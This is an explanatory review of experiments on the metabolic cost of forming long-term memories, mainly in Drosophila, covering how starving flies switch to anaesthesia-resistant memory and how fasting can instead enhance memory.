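# The energy cost of forming memories, and why animals stop forming them when food is short

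## Memory, synapses and the energy they use

Forming a lasting memory takes energy, and some animals stop forming such memories when food is short. The clearest case is the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* (2013), Plaçais and Preat reported that starving flies stop forming the kind of memory of an unpleasant event that takes the most energy, and instead form a shorter-lived kind that takes less. When the researchers artificially activated a few neurons so that starving flies formed the more energy-intensive kind anyway, those flies died about 30% sooner than starving flies given the same training without the activation.

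Findings like this one bear on how much energy a lasting memory takes, how a brain ties forming memories to its food supply, and whether mammals do anything similar. They are also relevant to metabolic theories of mind in philosophy, which hold that having a mind or experience depends on being a living body that uses energy to maintain itself. If a living body must use its own energy reserves to learn and a learning machine doesn't, that might support a theory of this kind, or it might only be a fact about how flies store information.

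### How a synapse changes, and what pays for it

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. When an electrical pulse (an action potential) reaches the end of the sending neuron, that neuron releases a chemical transmitter, and receptor proteins on the receiving neuron respond to it. The strength of the synapse is the size of that response. Neuroscientists think that changes in synaptic strength, called synaptic plasticity, are the physical basis of learning. A synapse can strengthen within minutes, either because the sending neuron releases more transmitter per pulse or because the receiving neuron has more receptors or more responsive ones.

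Quick changes of this sort use proteins that the synapse already has. Enzymes modify those proteins, for instance by attaching phosphate groups, and the change fades as other enzymes undo the modification. A lasting change usually involves enlarging the contact between the two neurons or adding new contacts, which takes material the synapse does not already have. Blum and Dubnau's *Parallel processing of olfactory memories in Drosophila* describes the usual model, in which short-lived plasticity relies on signals that stay at the synapse, while stable plasticity needs a signal to the cell's nucleus. There, a protein called CREB helps turn on genes, and the cell makes new proteins from them.

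The new proteins still have to reach the right synapses among the thousands a neuron may have. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (Li and van Rossum, 2020) summarises the experiments on this problem, which are known as synaptic tagging and capture. Stimulation leaves a temporary change and a molecular tag at a synapse. Only strong stimulation makes the cell produce the new proteins, but once they exist, every tagged synapse receives some and keeps its change. The process that turns a fresh, fading change or memory into a lasting one is called consolidation.

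The cell gets the energy for nearly all of this from ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a small molecule that releases energy when the cell splits off one of its three phosphate groups. Cells keep only a small stock of ATP and constantly rebuild it with energy from food, which in the brain means mostly glucose. Because so many processes use ATP, biologists often measure energy use in ATP molecules. Building protein takes a lot of energy, since the cell uses several ATP molecules to add each amino acid to a chain.

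The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but accounts for about 20% of its resting energy use, according to Li and van Rossum. Most of that energy goes to signalling. Each action potential and each response at a synapse lets charged atoms leak across the neuron's membrane, and pumps that run on ATP have to move them back. Changing synapses takes additional energy, which is hard to detect against this background use. Experimenters can get around this difficulty by training flies, taking away their food and water, and counting the hours until they die.

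### Teaching a fly to avoid a smell

Nearly all the fly experiments use one procedure, with small variations. *Cold Shock Disrupts Massed Training-Elicited Memory in Drosophila* (Bourouliti and Skoulakis, 2022) gives typical settings. A group of flies smells one odour while receiving twelve 90-volt electric shocks, each lasting 1.25 seconds, with about four seconds between them. After 30 seconds' rest, the flies smell a second odour without shocks. Untrained flies dislike both odours about equally, so any later difference in how they respond to the two must come from the training. This is aversive learning. In the appetitive version, the experimenter pairs the odour with sugar, and the flies have to be hungry.

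To test memory, the experimenter puts the flies at the centre of a T-shaped maze with one odour coming from each arm. The flies have a minute or so to choose (one minute in *Debra, a Protein Mediating Lysosomal Degradation, Is Required for Long-Term Memory*, ninety seconds in the cold-shock experiments). The memory score is the percentage of flies that avoid the shocked odour minus the percentage that go towards it. An even split scores 0, a score of 50 means that three flies in four chose correctly, and a score of 100 means that all of them did. After five lessons in a row, Bourouliti and Skoulakis's flies scored about 76 when tested eight minutes later and about 20 the next day, when about 60 flies in 100 chose correctly. Because the score describes a group, it is a poor measure of how well any single fly remembers.

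The learning happens mainly in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain where information about smells meets information about good and bad outcomes. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* (Leadbeater and Watrobska, 2025) describes the circuit. Each odour activates a different small set of mushroom body neurons, and the shock activates a cluster of neurons that release dopamine onto the mushroom body. Where an active odour neuron and an active dopamine neuron meet, the odour neuron's nearby connections to certain output neurons weaken. Those output neurons drive the fly to approach, so it approaches less the next time it meets the odour. Sugar works through another cluster of dopamine neurons, which sit beside the outputs that drive avoidance. Learning weakens synapses in this model, so "plasticity" has to include weakening as well as the strengthening that much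 of the literature describes.

### Long-term memory and anaesthesia-resistant memory

To produce a memory that lasts a day or more, experimenters repeat the shock lesson, usually five to ten times. In spaced training the flies rest for about fifteen minutes between lessons, while in massed training they get almost no break. The number of shocks is the same, but memory lasts up to 48 hours after massed training and can last a week after spaced training, according to *Diverting glial glycolytic flux towards neurons is a memory-relevant role of Drosophila CRH-like signalling* (2024).

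Researchers have not settled why rest matters so much. Leadbeater and Watrobska describe one proposal based on the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which a stimulus sets off one chemical cascade that is over within 15 minutes and another that takes 45 minutes to peak. The two peaks never coincide after a single stimulus, but they do after a series with the right gaps, and this overlap may trigger lasting storage. Leadbeater and Watrobska add that such selectivity would be useful because an association that keeps recurring over time is a better guide to the future than one that occurred in a single burst.

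Spaced aversive training produces long-term memory (LTM), which needs new protein. The other kind of lasting memory, anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM), forms after a single lesson or massed training and needs no new protein. Its name comes from the way researchers found it. Chilling flies on ice for a couple of minutes makes them stop moving. Flies chilled straight after a lesson lose the memory entirely, but flies chilled two hours later lose only part of it, and the part that survives is ARM. Bourouliti and Skoulakis (2022), in *Anesthesia Resistant Memories in Drosophila, a Working Perspective*, remark that nobody knows whether cold anaesthetises flies or merely immobilises them.

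Researchers cannot tell from a memory score alone which kind of memory produced it, so they use drugs and mutants. Cycloheximide, which stops cells from building protein, lowers the next-day score after spaced training but not after massed training. The drug pCPA, which blocks production of the transmitter serotonin, has the opposite effect, impairing anesthesia-resistant memory (ARM) but not long-term memory (LTM). Flies with faulty *crammer* or *tequila* genes are poor at LTM but normal at ARM, while flies with a faulty *radish* gene lack ARM. If a group of flies scores well the next day, and pCPA lowers that score but cycloheximide does not, those flies formed ARM. The claim that starving flies change the kind of memory they form depends on this sort of inference.

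When Bourouliti and Skoulakis chilled flies two hours after massed training, the next-day memory score fell from about 20 to about 8, which should not happen if massed training produces only cold-resistant memory. They conclude that it produces two kinds of memory that don't need new protein, one of which takes longer to become stable. Most researchers who study the energy used in memory call both kinds anesthesia-resistant memory (ARM). Grouping them makes little difference when estimating energy use, since neither needs new protein.

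The distinction between LTM and ARM is much less clear when flies learn with a sugar reward. Krashes and Waddell showed in 2008 that one two-minute lesson pairing an odour with sugar gives flies a memory that lasts for days. Cycloheximide disrupts this memory, as expected for LTM, but so does the *radish* mutation, whose effect is supposed to identify ARM. When researchers contrast LTM, which takes a lot of energy to form, with ARM, which takes little, they are referring to aversive learning.

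### Whether LTM and ARM exclude each other

Researchers disagree about whether a fly can hold LTM and ARM of the same lesson at once. The older view was that the two coexist for about a day after spaced training. Isabel, Pascual and Preat (2004), in *Exclusive consolidated memory phases in Drosophila*, argued that forming LTM extinguishes ARM. Their main evidence came from flies that lack part of the mushroom bodies and cannot form LTM. Spaced training still erased ARM in these flies, so they remembered less the more they were trained. Plaçais and Preat later found that pCPA, a drug that impairs ARM, did not affect the next-day memory of well-fed flies after spaced training, which also suggests that these flies had no ARM left.

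Some evidence suggests that ARM does form after spaced training. Bourouliti and Skoulakis chilled flies two hours after such training, and an hour later the flies still scored about 35, against 51 for flies that had not been chilled. They think the surviving memory is probably ARM. They tested at three hours, whereas *When Learning Causes Amnesia*, a commentary on the work of Isabel and colleagues, reports the loss in that group's flies at five hours, and the pCPA result concerns the next day. The findings could be consistent if ARM forms after spaced training and then disappears.

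*Spaced Training Forms Complementary Long-Term Memories of Opposite Valence in Drosophila* (2020) raises a harder complication. The standard test offers a choice between the odour paired with shock and the safe one, so a fly can score well by avoiding the first or by approaching the second. When the experimenters tested each odour against an unfamiliar one, they found that spaced training had taught the flies to do both. In their review of ARM, Bourouliti and Skoulakis point out that the avoidance memory looks much like ARM: it resists drugs that block protein synthesis, does not depend on rest intervals and fades faster than the memory that the other odour is safe. On that reading, what is usually called LTM is partly a memory of safety and partly something like ARM. But pCPA should then have lowered the score of the well-fed flies, and it did not.

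This dispute has limited bearing on the energy question, because both sides agree that flies make new protein for one component of memory after spaced training and not for the other. It does affect how to describe a starving fly. Either the fly switches from one memory to another, or it forms only the one that takes less energy, which it would have formed anyway.

### The nearest counterparts in mammals

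Much of the research on lasting synaptic change in mammals concerns long-term potentiation, or LTP. An experimenter sends rapid bursts of pulses down a bundle of nerve fibres, often in a slice of hippocampus (a brain region that many new memories depend on), and the synapses at the other end then respond more strongly for hours. Early LTP fades and can form even when a drug blocks protein synthesis, while late LTP lasts and needs new protein. Li and van Rossum class early LTP with ARM, as a temporary change that a cell can make without new protein, and late LTP likewise belongs with LTM.

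The comparison between LTP and fly memory is helpful but loose. LTP is a state of synapses, whereas experimenters infer ARM from the choices of a group of flies. Mouse behaviour matches the fly pattern only in part. When training adapts a reflex eye movement, massed sessions give mice a shorter memory that does not need new protein, much as in flies. In fear conditioning, however, a drug that blocks protein synthesis impairs memory after both massed and spaced training, as Bourouliti and Skoulakis note in their review. A finding about the energy used by late LTP in a rat therefore does not necessarily apply to LTM in a fly, or the other way round.

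### Three costs that are easy to confuse

"The cost of memory" can mean at least three things, one of which is the cost of having a brain that can learn, whether or not the animal ever learns anything. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, cite their earlier finding that flies bred for better learning compete less well as larvae. Burns, Foucaud and Mery (2010), in *Costs of memory*, note that research on vertebrates long dominated the field, as did the assumption that ability, brain size and metabolic cost are linked. That assumption concerns the standing cost of the brain and doesn't provide an estimate for any single memory.

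Mery and Kawecki use the term "operating cost" for the cost of using the ability to learn, as when an animal forms a particular memory. To look for it, they propose taking animals of the same genetic stock, making only some of them learn, and seeing whether the learners do worse. This comparison holds the standing cost fixed, but it still needs a control for the stress of training, since shocks and bad tastes may harm an animal that learns nothing from them.

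Memories can also take resources after they form. Dukas (1999), in *Costs of Memory*, argues that animals must continually use resources to maintain and repair stored information so that it stays accurate. How much this takes is unclear. Leadbeater and Watrobska mention leaf-cutting ants in which the density of synaptic endings rises as a long-term memory forms, then returns to its starting level while the ants still remember, so the extra energy used to form a memory may not be needed to keep it. Recall can use resources too. Lagasse, Devaud and Mery (2009), in *A Switch from Cycloheximide-Resistant Consolidated Memory to Cycloheximide-Sensitive Reconsolidation and Extinction*, found that a fly memory that did not depend on new protein can come to depend on it after the fly recalls it. Starved flies in survival experiments die within a day or so of training, so these experiments measure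 the effect of forming a memory and, at most, of keeping it for the first hours.

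## What forming a long-term memory costs an insect

The best-known evidence that forming a long-term memory (LTM) has a cost for insects comes from one short experiment on fruit flies. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) gave flies either spaced or massed lessons, then took away their food and water and recorded when they died. Flies that had just formed LTM died on average four hours (19%) sooner than controls, according to Fagan's (2005) report for the news site Alzforum. Flies that had formed anesthesia-resistant memory (ARM) lived as long as the controls.

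### The lessons and the controls

The flies learned to avoid an odour paired with a mechanical shock rather than an electric one. Mery, Pont and colleagues (2007) used the same procedure and describe it in *Experimental evolution of olfactory memory in Drosophila melanogaster*. Each lesson had two odours, which lasted 30 seconds each and were each followed by a minute of odourless air. During the first odour, a laboratory shaker vibrated the flies' vial for one second in every five. The flies had five lessons, with 20 minutes of rest between them in the spaced version.

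Both groups therefore smelled the same odours and got the same amount of shaking. If the shaking had harmed the flies, the massed group should have died early too, and it didn't. However, five massed lessons take 15 minutes and five spaced ones take more than an hour and a half, so the longer session might itself have weakened the flies. The other controls help to address this. They received the odours and the shocks separately, so they had nothing to associate. After Mery and Kawecki allowed for the effect of each stimulus alone, the flies that formed LTM still lost about a fifth of their survival time.

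The four-hour difference is 19% of about 21 hours, so the controls must have lived for roughly 21 hours and the flies with long-term memory for roughly 17. Massed training had "no detectable effect", though it may have had a cost too small for this test to detect.

Fagan concluded that protein synthesis weakened the flies. That is a reasonable guess, but survival times cannot confirm it, because spaced training also sets off slow rhythmic activity in certain dopamine neurons and makes mushroom body neurons use more fuel, and either might contribute. Mery and Kawecki were more interested in what the difference meant for evolution. If LTM makes a fly more vulnerable and ARM does not, that may help explain why flies have kept ARM as a separate form of lasting memory.

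### Whether the flies died of thirst

Accounts of the experiment disagree about how the flies were stressed. Mery and Kawecki wrote of "extreme stress (such as desiccation)", or drying out. Plaçais and Preat, like Fagan, describe the flies as deprived of food and water, and *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases in Drosophila* refers to "food and water stress". Some later papers on the energy used in learning mention only starvation. The difference matters because a fly that has water but no food dies when it runs out of fuel, while a fly that has neither may die of water loss before its fuel runs out.

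Mery and Kawecki's flies seem more likely to have died of thirst than of starvation. They had been eating normally until shortly before training, so they started with full reserves. Plaçais and Preat kept flies on water alone for 21 hours before training and 24 hours after it, and those flies could still choose between odours in a maze. Starving fruit flies can live from about 20 hours, in males of sensitive strains, to more than 200 hours, in females of lines bred to resist starvation. Mery and Kawecki's controls lived about 21 hours, at the very bottom of that range. Strain, sex and earlier diet all affect these figures, so the comparison is rough, but most of the controls probably had not run out of energy.

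The energy explanation can still hold, but it needs an extra step. Insects lose water vapour through their breathing openings, so a fly that takes in more oxygen to burn more fuel may also dry out faster. Flies also store carbohydrate as glycogen, which holds water that the body can use as it breaks the glycogen down. A fly that used up glycogen while forming a memory might therefore have had less water to draw on later. Other explanations have little to do with energy. Flies that had just formed a memory of a shock might have dried out because they moved about more or excreted more.

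Mery and Kawecki's result shows that forming LTM leaves a fly less able to survive without food and water. It does not show how much energy the memory took, and converting the four lost hours into joules requires assuming that the flies died when their energy ran out. Repeating the experiment with water but no food would test that assumption. Plaçais and Preat also withheld water when they tested the survival of flies forced to form LTM, so their test leaves the question open. However, their flies had already been starving before the training, which makes a shortage of energy a more plausible cause of death in their experiment.

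### Egg-laying in flies that had to keep learning

A year earlier, Mery and Kawecki had looked for an operating cost of learning by counting the eggs of flies they had bred for learning over 57 generations. In each generation they gave the flies an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Several hours later they gave them both jellies without the quinine. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter, and laid their eggs on the other, contributed more offspring to the next generation.

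Mery and Kawecki took five of these High-learning lines and five Low-learning lines, which they had kept under the same conditions without selecting for learning. From each line they filled two cages with 50 males and 50 females. In one cage the flies had to learn. Quinine made the pineapple jelly bitter for three hours on the first day and the orange jelly bitter for three hours on the second, and this two-day cycle ran twelve times. After each bitter session the experimenters put in fresh jellies without quinine and counted the eggs laid on them over the next three hours. The other cage had the same routine without quinine. Overnight, all the flies had only plain agar with a little yeast, which probably kept them short of nutrients. Mery and Kawecki did this partly because a trade-off is easier to detect in animals under stress.

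After 24 days about 70% of the flies were still alive, whether or not they had to learn. But from about day 12, High-learning flies that had to learn laid progressively fewer eggs than High-learning flies that did not. Low-learning flies were exposed to the same quinine and learned nothing detectable from it, and they laid as many eggs with the quinine routine as without it. The drop in the High-learning flies was therefore not simply the effect of a bitter diet.

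However, the decline was statistically clear in only two of the five High-learning lines, and one line showed no decline. Over the last three cycles, the lines that still learned well had lost the most eggs. The correlation was very strong (−0.93), but it rests on five points.

Mery and Kawecki considered three explanations. One was that the High-learning flies had become more sensitive to quinine, which would make them learn better about quinine but also make them sicker. They thought this unlikely, partly because the same lines also learned better when the reward was sugar. Another was interference between memories. The flies learned to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next, so they may have ended up regarding both as bad and held on to their eggs. The cost would then come from the flies' decisions, not their metabolism. But in that case the lines most prone to interference should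 have learned poorly and laid few eggs, whereas the lines that learned well laid fewer eggs.

The remaining explanation was that the brain used energy and protein that were then unavailable for eggs. This fits the negative correlation best, but Mery and Kawecki acknowledged having no direct evidence that the flies had moved resources between the brain and eggs.

Even if that explanation is right, the 2004 result is not specific to LTM. The experimenters tested memory in the three hours after each bitter session, when shorter-lived kinds of memory could have guided the flies. For 24 days the flies learned, replaced what they had learned and learned again, and the experiment cannot separate the cost of storing a lasting memory from that of everything else involved.

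### Flies bred to learn, whether or not they learn anything

Breeding experiments support a separate claim, that being able to learn puts an insect at a disadvantage even when it isn't forming memories. Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that larvae from fly lines bred for better learning were weaker competitors, perhaps because genes for better learning change how a fly builds or maintains its nervous system.

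In the selection experiments of *Learning ability and longevity*, flies bred for better learning also lived shorter lives, and flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, although this difference disappeared as they aged. Breeding for better learning did not affect how well flies resisted drying out, whereas Mery and Kawecki found that ordinary flies resisted it less well after forming long-term memories. This suggests that the inherited cost of better learning is different from the cost of forming a memory.

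The inherited cost of learning well is also hard to attribute to LTM. In 2007, Mery and colleagues tested seven High-learning lines with the odour-and-shaking lessons and found that they beat the Low-learning lines at both ARM and LTM. The cost may come from either kind of memory or from learning faster in the first place. Among the seven lines, those with the best ARM tended to have the worst LTM, with a correlation of −0.75 when the researchers first tested them and −0.89 six generations later.

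Lagasse, Moreno, Preat and Mery (2012) bred some lines of flies for better long-term memory (LTM) and others for better anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM). Each kind of line got worse at the memory it had not been selected for. According to Plaçais and Preat's summary, males from the lines with better LTM lived shorter lives, and males from the lines with better ARM lived longer ones. Females bred for better LTM did not live shorter lives. If LTM simply used up something that every fly needs to stay alive, these females should have died earlier too, unless they could make up the loss in some way that males could not.

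These claims should be kept separate mainly because they rest on different comparisons. In the 2005 experiment, flies from the same stock were trained differently and then exposed to the same stress, so the difference in survival must come from the training. In the breeding experiments, the flies differ in their genes, and a gene that improves memory can also shorten life in some way unrelated to memory, even in a fly that forms no extra memories.

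### Why a negative correlation need not mean a shared budget

The usual explanation for results like these is that an animal has limited energy and material, so whatever it uses for learning it cannot use for eggs or survival. Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nematode mind* that two traits can be negatively correlated for other reasons.

One gene often affects several traits. Insulin signalling and the related TOR pathway, for instance, respond to food availability and influence learning, lifespan and immunity. A mutation in such a pathway could both improve memory and shorten life, even if the memory took no energy away from survival. Natural selection can also favour combinations of traits. If animals that mature early do best when they also learn quickly, the genes for both will become common together, and a short life may come with them.

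Zwoinska and colleagues studied nematode worms with a defective *nrde-3* gene, which normally helps cells to silence other genes. The mutant worms developed faster than normal worms and died sooner under stressful light. They also tended to be worse at learning to avoid an odour, though no worse at learning to approach one. If anything, the shorter life went with poorer learning, whereas a simple trade-off between learning and lifespan would predict better learning.

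A second weakness of the budget argument is that forming a memory may use energy without producing a correlation. An animal that can eat more can replace that energy and lose nothing elsewhere, so an experiment on well-fed animals may find no trade-off even if the memory took a good deal of energy. A failure to find a trade-off is therefore hard to interpret.

### Bees and wasps

Results from other insects are mixed. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism* lists several reported trade-offs between learning and other traits, including poorer foraging in bumblebees and fewer offspring in butterflies. *What are the costs of learning?* reports only modest trade-offs in parasitoid wasps bred to learn an association quickly. The researchers tracked the wasps' memory for five days and found no sign that better memory at one stage meant worse memory at another.

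Jaumann, Scudelari and Naug (2013) found that honeybees survived less well after spaced odour training, which looks like the fly result. They also found that the relationship runs both ways, since bees that were short of energy had poorer memory. In bumblebees, however, Watrobska and others (2024) found no trade-off between investment in learning and reproductive success. The two findings don't contradict each other, since one concerns survival and the other reproduction, but the bumblebee result shows that a cost found in one species or measure need not appear in another.

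A more direct approach is to measure how much an animal eats and how much energy it uses after it learns. Watrobska, Codd and colleagues (2026) measured both in *No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees*. They strapped foraging bees into small tubes and gave each one eight training trials, ten minutes apart, in which a drop of sugar solution followed an odour. Bees that have learned the association stick out their tongues when they smell the odour, and the trained bees still did so three days later.

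In the first experiment, each bee then spent up to 20 hours within reach of two fine glass tubes, one holding sugar solution and the other water, while a camera recorded the levels. Trained bees drank about 1.3 times as much sugar solution as controls, and the difference appeared about five hours after the lessons. They drank no more water than controls, which suggests that they weren't drinking the extra sugar solution out of thirst. Flies also eat more sugar after spaced training, but thirst could explain that result.

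The result is less firm than the headline figure suggests. It comes only from the bees that lasted the full 20 hours, which were 30 of the 75 trained bees and 28 of the 72 controls. Some of the others died or could no longer reach the tubes, and some emptied a tube early, so the totals leave out some of the heaviest drinkers. Watrobska and colleagues also compared drinking rates in a larger number of bees, including many that dropped out. Trained bees drank faster on average, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The bees that remembered best also did not drink the most.

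The second experiment measured how much carbon dioxide the bees gave off, a rough guide to how much fuel they were burning. One bee produces so little that the researchers measured bees in groups of five, before the lessons and at intervals afterwards. This time there were two control groups. One received sugar on the same schedule but no odours. The other received both, but five minutes apart so that the bees could not link them.

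| Change in carbon dioxide output since before training | Trained | Odour and sugar apart | Sugar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | +15% | +4% | +4% |
| After 4 hours | −1% | −18% | −28% |
| After 24 hours | +8% | −2% | −2% |

The trained bees had the highest figure every time, but the groups varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. In one version of the analysis, the estimated effect of training was a rise of about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 19. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or with quite a large one. The title's phrase "no detectable evidence" is accurate, but it does not mean that forming the memory took no energy.

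Watrobska and colleagues suggest that the bees got the energy for the memory by eating more, and that the extra fuel use was too small or too local to detect in the breath of five whole bees. The neurons that form the memory are a tiny part of a bee, and the rest of its body also produces carbon dioxide. Their explanation may well be right, but the only control bees in the drinking experiment received sugar alone and never entered the training apparatus or smelled the odours. The trained bees might have drunk more because of those experiences, not because they had formed a memory. A control group that received the odours and the sugar separately, as in the second experiment, would show which it was.

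## How a starving fly stops forming costly memories

If forming a long-term memory (LTM) leaves a fly less able to survive without food, a fly that is already starving would do better not to form one. Plaçais and Preat tested whether starving flies do stop by using aversive lessons, which researchers had always given to well-fed flies because flies only have to be hungry for sugar lessons.

### What a starving fly remembers the next day

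Plaçais and Preat gave flies water but no food for 21 hours, put them through spaced training, and kept them on water alone for another 24 hours before the test. The starved flies still avoided the smell that had come with shocks. Plaçais and Preat used mutants and drugs to find out which kind of memory the flies were using.

The first test used flies with a faulty *crammer* or *tequila* gene, which are poor at long-term memory (LTM) but normal at anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM). When well fed, both mutants did much worse than normal flies the next day, but after starvation they did as well as normal flies. This would be expected if starved flies form no LTM, because a fault in the LTM machinery would then make no difference. Since both mutants gave the same result, an oddity of one strain is unlikely to explain it. Starving the flies for 18 or 24 hours before training gave similar results.

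Mutants may differ from normal flies in other ways, so the researchers also gave drugs to normal flies. Cycloheximide, which blocks protein synthesis, lowered the next-day score of fed flies but not of starved ones. pCPA, which impairs ARM, lowered the score of starved flies but not of fed ones, which is evidence that the starved flies had formed ARM. Cycloheximide's lack of effect in starved flies would be weak evidence by itself, since they might have swallowed less of the drug or responded to it less. But in a later experiment it lowered the scores of starved flies that the researchers had forced to form LTM, so the drug works in starving animals.

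Flies that ate sugar just before training formed long-term memories again, so a day without food had not damaged their ability to form them.

Plaçais and Preat favour the view that starving flies switch to ARM over the view that they would have formed it anyway. In their experiments, starvation also improved ARM after a single lesson and after massed training, however long the flies had starved, as expected if hunger removes something that normally holds ARM back. Another laboratory, whose work on fasting appears below, found no such improvement after a 16-hour fast. Its flies ate after training and those of Plaçais and Preat may not have, which could explain the difference.

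Either way, the starving fly loses little at first by not forming LTM. ARM guides it well enough a day later. It would need LTM only after several days, when ARM has faded, and a fly that finds no food will not live that long.

### The dopamine neurons that open the way to LTM

The researchers then looked for where in the brain hunger has this effect. Their laboratory had already found that LTM depends on two pairs of dopamine neurons, called MV1 and MP1, which connect to the mushroom bodies. During the rests between spaced lessons, the activity of these neurons rises and falls together in slow waves, each lasting seconds. The waves suppress ARM and start LTM consolidation.

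To see how starvation affects the waves, Plaçais and Preat gave MV1 and MP1 a protein that glows more brightly as calcium builds up inside an active neuron. After spaced training, fed flies showed large, regular waves, while starved flies showed a much weaker signal with no regular rhythm. Even without training, these neurons were less active in starved flies than in fed ones.

Hunger might have weakened the waves and prevented LTM separately, without one causing the other. To test this, the researchers bred flies whose dopamine neurons carried a channel that opens above 28°C and makes the neurons fire. They starved the flies, trained them at 25°C, and blew air at 31°C over them for the first minute of each rest. One minute of heat sets off waves that last 15 to 30 minutes. The starved flies formed a memory that cycloheximide impaired, which identifies it as LTM.

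The same heating did not make starved flies without the channel form LTM, so the warmth was not responsible. The genetic tool also put the channel in some cells other than dopamine neurons. In another group of flies, the researchers blocked the channel in the dopamine neurons but left it in the other cells. Those flies did not form LTM either, so the dopamine neurons were the cause. However, the tool puts the channel in three pairs of these neurons, so the experiment does not exclude a contribution from the third pair.

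Hunger inhibits MP1 through neuropeptide F, a signalling molecule related to one in mammals. According to the review *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* (2018), this inhibition also lets a hungry fly go after smells it has learned to link with food. When a fly is fed, MP1 activity keeps it from acting on its memories of sugar.

This allows another explanation for why starving flies don't form aversive LTM. Hunger may quieten MP1 mainly to make flies seek food, and the energy saved on memory may be a by-product. Plaçais and Preat think the mechanism serves partly, and perhaps mainly, to prevent a dangerous use of energy. Their survival experiment can show that the shutdown helps a starving fly, but not that it evolved for that reason.

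### What happens when starving flies are forced to form LTM

For the survival test, the researchers trained starved flies with the same heating method, then left them without food or water until they died. All the flies carried the gene for the heat-sensitive channel. In half of them, a second gene stopped the dopamine neurons from producing the channel, so those flies received the same training and heat but did not form LTM. The flies whose neurons fired died about 30% sooner, with 36 flies in each group.

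Two further controls tested whether the treatment killed flies in some other way. Heating flies without training them did not affect their survival, whether or not their dopamine neurons responded to the heat, so firing these neurons is not harmful in itself. Flies that received the smells and the shocks separately, along with the heat, did not die significantly sooner either, which rules out the combined stress of shocks, smells and active neurons as the cause. Only flies that could link the smell with the shock, and whose dopamine neurons fired during the rests, died early.

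Plaçais and Preat conclude that the shorter survival was "unequivocally attributable" to forming the memory. That is the best explanation, but "unequivocally" is a little strong. The statistical test of whether lessons and firing neurons do more harm together than separately gave a p-value of about 0.03, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. As with Mery and Kawecki's flies, the experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from new protein, extra fuel use or thirst. MP1 does drive the extra fuel use in the mushroom bodies, according to *A temporally restricted function of the dopamine receptor Dop1R2 during memory formation* (2025).

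### Mild hunger has the opposite effect

Preat told National Geographic's *Starving Flies Must Shut Down Long-Term Memories or Die* that it was "very surprising that things are apparently so clean and simple". But in the same issue of *Science* as Preat's study, Hirano, Masuda and colleagues (2013) reported that fasting can help flies form aversive long-term memories (*Fasting launches CRTC to facilitate long-term memory formation in Drosophila*).

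The group wanted to know why one lesson is enough for LTM with sugar but not with shocks. Researchers always starve flies before sugar lessons, so the group tested whether fasting made the difference by starving flies before a single lesson with shocks. According to *CREB-regulated transcription coactivator*, The Interactive Fly's reference page on one of the genes involved, next-day memory improved with fasting, was best after 16 hours without food, and was back to the level of fed flies after 20 to 24 hours. Memory one hour after the lesson did not improve, and cycloheximide removed the next-day gain, so the memory that fasting added needs new protein.

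The researchers had put the flies back on food after the lesson, and the meal might have acted as a reward that strengthened the memory. To test this, they let some flies eat between the fast and the lesson. Four hours of eating prevented LTM after a sugar lesson, but the fast still improved memory of the shock. After six hours of eating, it no longer did. The fast therefore improves aversive memory for some hours after the flies have lost interest in sugar.

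If the flies got no food after the lesson, the fast did not help them form memories. Hirano and Saitoe (2013), in *Hunger and memory; CRTC coordinates long-term memory with the physiological state, hunger*, attributed the difference between their results and those of Plaçais and Preat to the length of the fast and the timing of food. The last row of this table shows the protocol of Plaçais and Preat, and the other rows come from Hirano's group.

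| Time without food before training | Lessons | Food after training | Next-day memory that needs new protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | Yes | No |
| 9–16 hours | One | Yes | Yes |
| 16 hours | One | No | No |
| 20–24 hours | One | Yes | No |
| 24 hours | Spaced | Yes | Yes |
| 18–24 hours | Spaced | No | No |

The results are compatible. Flies that had gone a day without food before spaced training still formed LTM if they could eat afterwards, but not if they couldn't. Food after training therefore seems to be the deciding factor, though differences between the two laboratories might also play a part. The account of the dopamine neurons doesn't explain how the flies that ate formed LTM, since the neurons' waves are already weak in starved flies after spaced training. Perhaps a meal strengthens the waves in time for consolidation.

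Food does not rescue the memory of a single lesson after a fast of 20 to 24 hours, so the length of the fast also matters. Hirano and Saitoe suggest that the silencing of the dopamine neurons may also explain this.

Unlike ordinary LTM, the memory that forms after a mild fast fades within four days. Both depend on CREB, which needs a partner protein to turn genes on. The partner is CBP after spaced lessons and CRTC after a fast. The Interactive Fly reports that CRTC moves into the nuclei of mushroom body neurons during a 16-hour fast. Reducing CRTC in the mushroom bodies prevented the fasting memory but left ordinary LTM intact, and reducing CBP had the reverse effect. Flies with a permanently active form of CRTC formed a lasting memory after one lesson without fasting.

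Insulin probably links food to CRTC activity. In flies, as in mammals, insulin signalling rises after eating and inactivates CRTC. Fed flies with one faulty copy of *chico*, a gene that cells need to respond to insulin, formed a lasting memory after one lesson, as fasting flies do.

*Spaced Training Forms Complementary Long-Term Memories of Opposite Valence in Drosophila*, from a second laboratory, also reports that flies fasted for 12 to 16 hours remembered a single lesson the next day if they ate after it. These flies learned only to avoid the shocked smell, whereas repeated lessons also teach flies to approach the safe one, so a fast can only partly replace repeated lessons.

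### Why hunger might help at first and then stop helping

A fly that has fasted for 16 hours has less energy than a fed one, yet it forms a protein-dependent memory that the fed fly does not. This is hard to reconcile with a simple view in which flies form fewer energy-intensive memories as their energy runs down. Hirano and Saitoe acknowledge the paradox. They propose that a hungry fly must soon take risks to find food, so a memory of danger is more useful to it. They compare this with the way hungry flies move about more, which also uses energy but may lead them to a meal. They infer that the fasting memory uses energy from its need for gene expression. A survival test like that of Plaçais and Preat would show whether forming it shortens a fly's life.

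They explain the loss of memory after a longer fast differently from Plaçais and Preat, arguing that a fly close to starving to death should care less about danger and go after any food it can find. On this view, the fly doesn't form the memory because the memory would hinder it, however much energy forming it would take.

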